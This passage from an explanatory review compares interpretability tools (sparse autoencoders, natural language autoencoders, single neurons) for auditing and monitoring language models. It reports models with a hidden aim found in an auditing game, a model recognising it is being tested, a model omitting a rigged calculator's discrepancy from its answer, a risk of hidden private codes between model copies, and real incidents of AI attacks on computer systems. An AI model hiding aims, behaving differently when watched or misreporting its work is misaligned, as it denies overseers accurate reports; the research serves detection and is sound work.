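Marks has made a different case for latents, which applies when someone can name a cue but can't separate it from the target with the available data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which Marks co-wrote, tests this on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier that learns gender fits the data as well as one that learns profession.

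The researchers found the latents that most affected the classifier's output. A person read the texts that activated each latent, judged which latents were about gender, and set those to zero. With the small model Pythia-70M, this raised accuracy at predicting profession from about 62% to about 88% on a balanced test set, which had men and women in both professions. Retraining the classifier with those latents removed raised accuracy to about 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

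Here the person's knowledge of the task replaces the missing labels, which a dense probe's unnamed weights don't allow.

But deleting words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies before the model reads them also removes much of the cue without an SAE, which weakens the example considerably. Gender is also a poor example of a problem without labels, since a researcher could easily collect other texts about men and women and train a probe on them.

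A more convincing test would use a cue that is hard to label and isn't tied to particular words, such as whether a writer sounds like an expert. Removing spurious latents in the 113-dataset and bioweapons studies improved results only slightly, if at all.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a rival to the SAE for exploratory work. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

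$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction.

Like an SAE, an NLA learns to reconstruct activations without concept labels, but it can use any words instead of a fixed list of latents. The NLAs Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explained between 60% and 80% of the variance.

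Training on reconstruction error alone doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing readable text. The two copies of the model could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

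One of their cases involved a problem nobody would have thought to label. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples. A program that identifies languages could also have found the mismatched pairs, but only after somebody thought to look for them.

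NLAs also did better than SAEs in the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both on general text without the invented documents and gave them to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to training data discovered the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

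The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. Its latents revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. By contrast, NLAs helped agents explain the habits but did not significantly increase the number of habits found. They did not help agents that could search only the early training text, where searching alone worked well.

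A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low for a single audit. If runs were independent, an auditor would need roughly 14 to 18 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with more than 70 at a 3% rate. The auditor would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The comparison is also not quite equal. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights, unlike an SAE's, contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. The NLA's information about the study may have come partly from those weights instead of the activation, and the researchers describe its training as drawing out knowledge that the model already had. This may not matter to an auditor, since the information came from the suspect model either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to treat an explanation as a reading of what the model was computing at that moment.

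The choice of layer had a large effect too. NLAs trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Invented details and high costs

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, one explanation for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

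A reader can check such claims against the text, but claims about what a model believes, which auditors care about most, are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, which matters because a model might behave better during a test. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware if any of them mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, it was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, on 16% of tests for destructive actions in coding, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

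A response counts if any one of its 50 explanations mentions an evaluation, which greatly raises these percentages. If the explanations were independent, 26% of responses would count even if only 0.6% of explanations mentioned an evaluation, since $1-0.994^{50}\approx0.26$. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare settings. It changed in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

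Once researchers know to look for evaluation awareness, they could also train a linear probe to detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work. They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the task was a test, but the model might not have suspected a test until asked, or might lie. Their results show that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but they didn't compare the three methods, so it's unclear which works best.

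The compute an NLA requires is a more definite disadvantage. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Describing one activation then takes about 500 generated tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. A linear probe needs only one dot product per token, and an SAE needs more compute than a probe but far less than an NLA.

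SAE latents still helped to check what the NLAs suggested. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then found independent evidence for this by tracing the influence of SAE latents on the output. A latent for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92.

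### Going back to single neurons

Another rival is the part of the model that SAEs were meant to replace. Each layer contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that reads the residual stream and adds to it. These neurons are different from the raw entries of the activation that the intervention tests called neurons. Neuron $j$ computes a single number $a_j$ and adds

$$a_j\,w_j$$

to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE latent's value multiplied by its decoder direction. The difference is that the model itself uses the neurons, so nobody has to train them, and together they make up the block's output without any reconstruction error.

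Researchers moved to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that neurons seemed this way partly because people looked only at the texts that activate a neuron and not at its output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the apostle John as the author of a Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

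Goodfire reached a similar view the same month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a language model also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy. A description such as "Colorado" rules out nearly all random passages, but it might not separate passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

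*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. For each target, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and a readout of their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

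This kind of detector needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to specify what it should detect. It is useful when a new kind of misuse first appears and an operator can describe the problem but has no examples. Latents picked by their automatic labels serve the same purpose, but in AxBench they did worse than word counts. Neurons need no dictionary, so they take less work to try first.

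Shone and Dunlap also used neurons when the target was unknown. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. OpenAI's search for the persona latent used a similar comparison. Both teams had a version of the model from before the problem appeared, which makes the search much easier. A company usually has such a version of its own models, but an outside auditor may not.

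### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team's main aim had been to understand models completely by breaking them down into interpretable components, and its best-known attempt to find these used SAE latents. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

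Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on computer systems, and people need to find out why.

Monitoring and investigation call for different tools. A monitor has to run on an enormous number of tokens and usually has a named target, so probes suit it well wherever someone can collect or generate examples. An investigation often begins without a target and can use far more resources on a single transcript. Latents are still an option for investigations, but NLAs, neurons and searches of the training data are now alternatives.

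Anthropic still works on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a fellows' project on SAEs that work with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Under the new priorities, though, a complete dictionary of features is no longer the main goal. A dictionary is now one tool among several, and it has to be justified by the problems it helps to solve.
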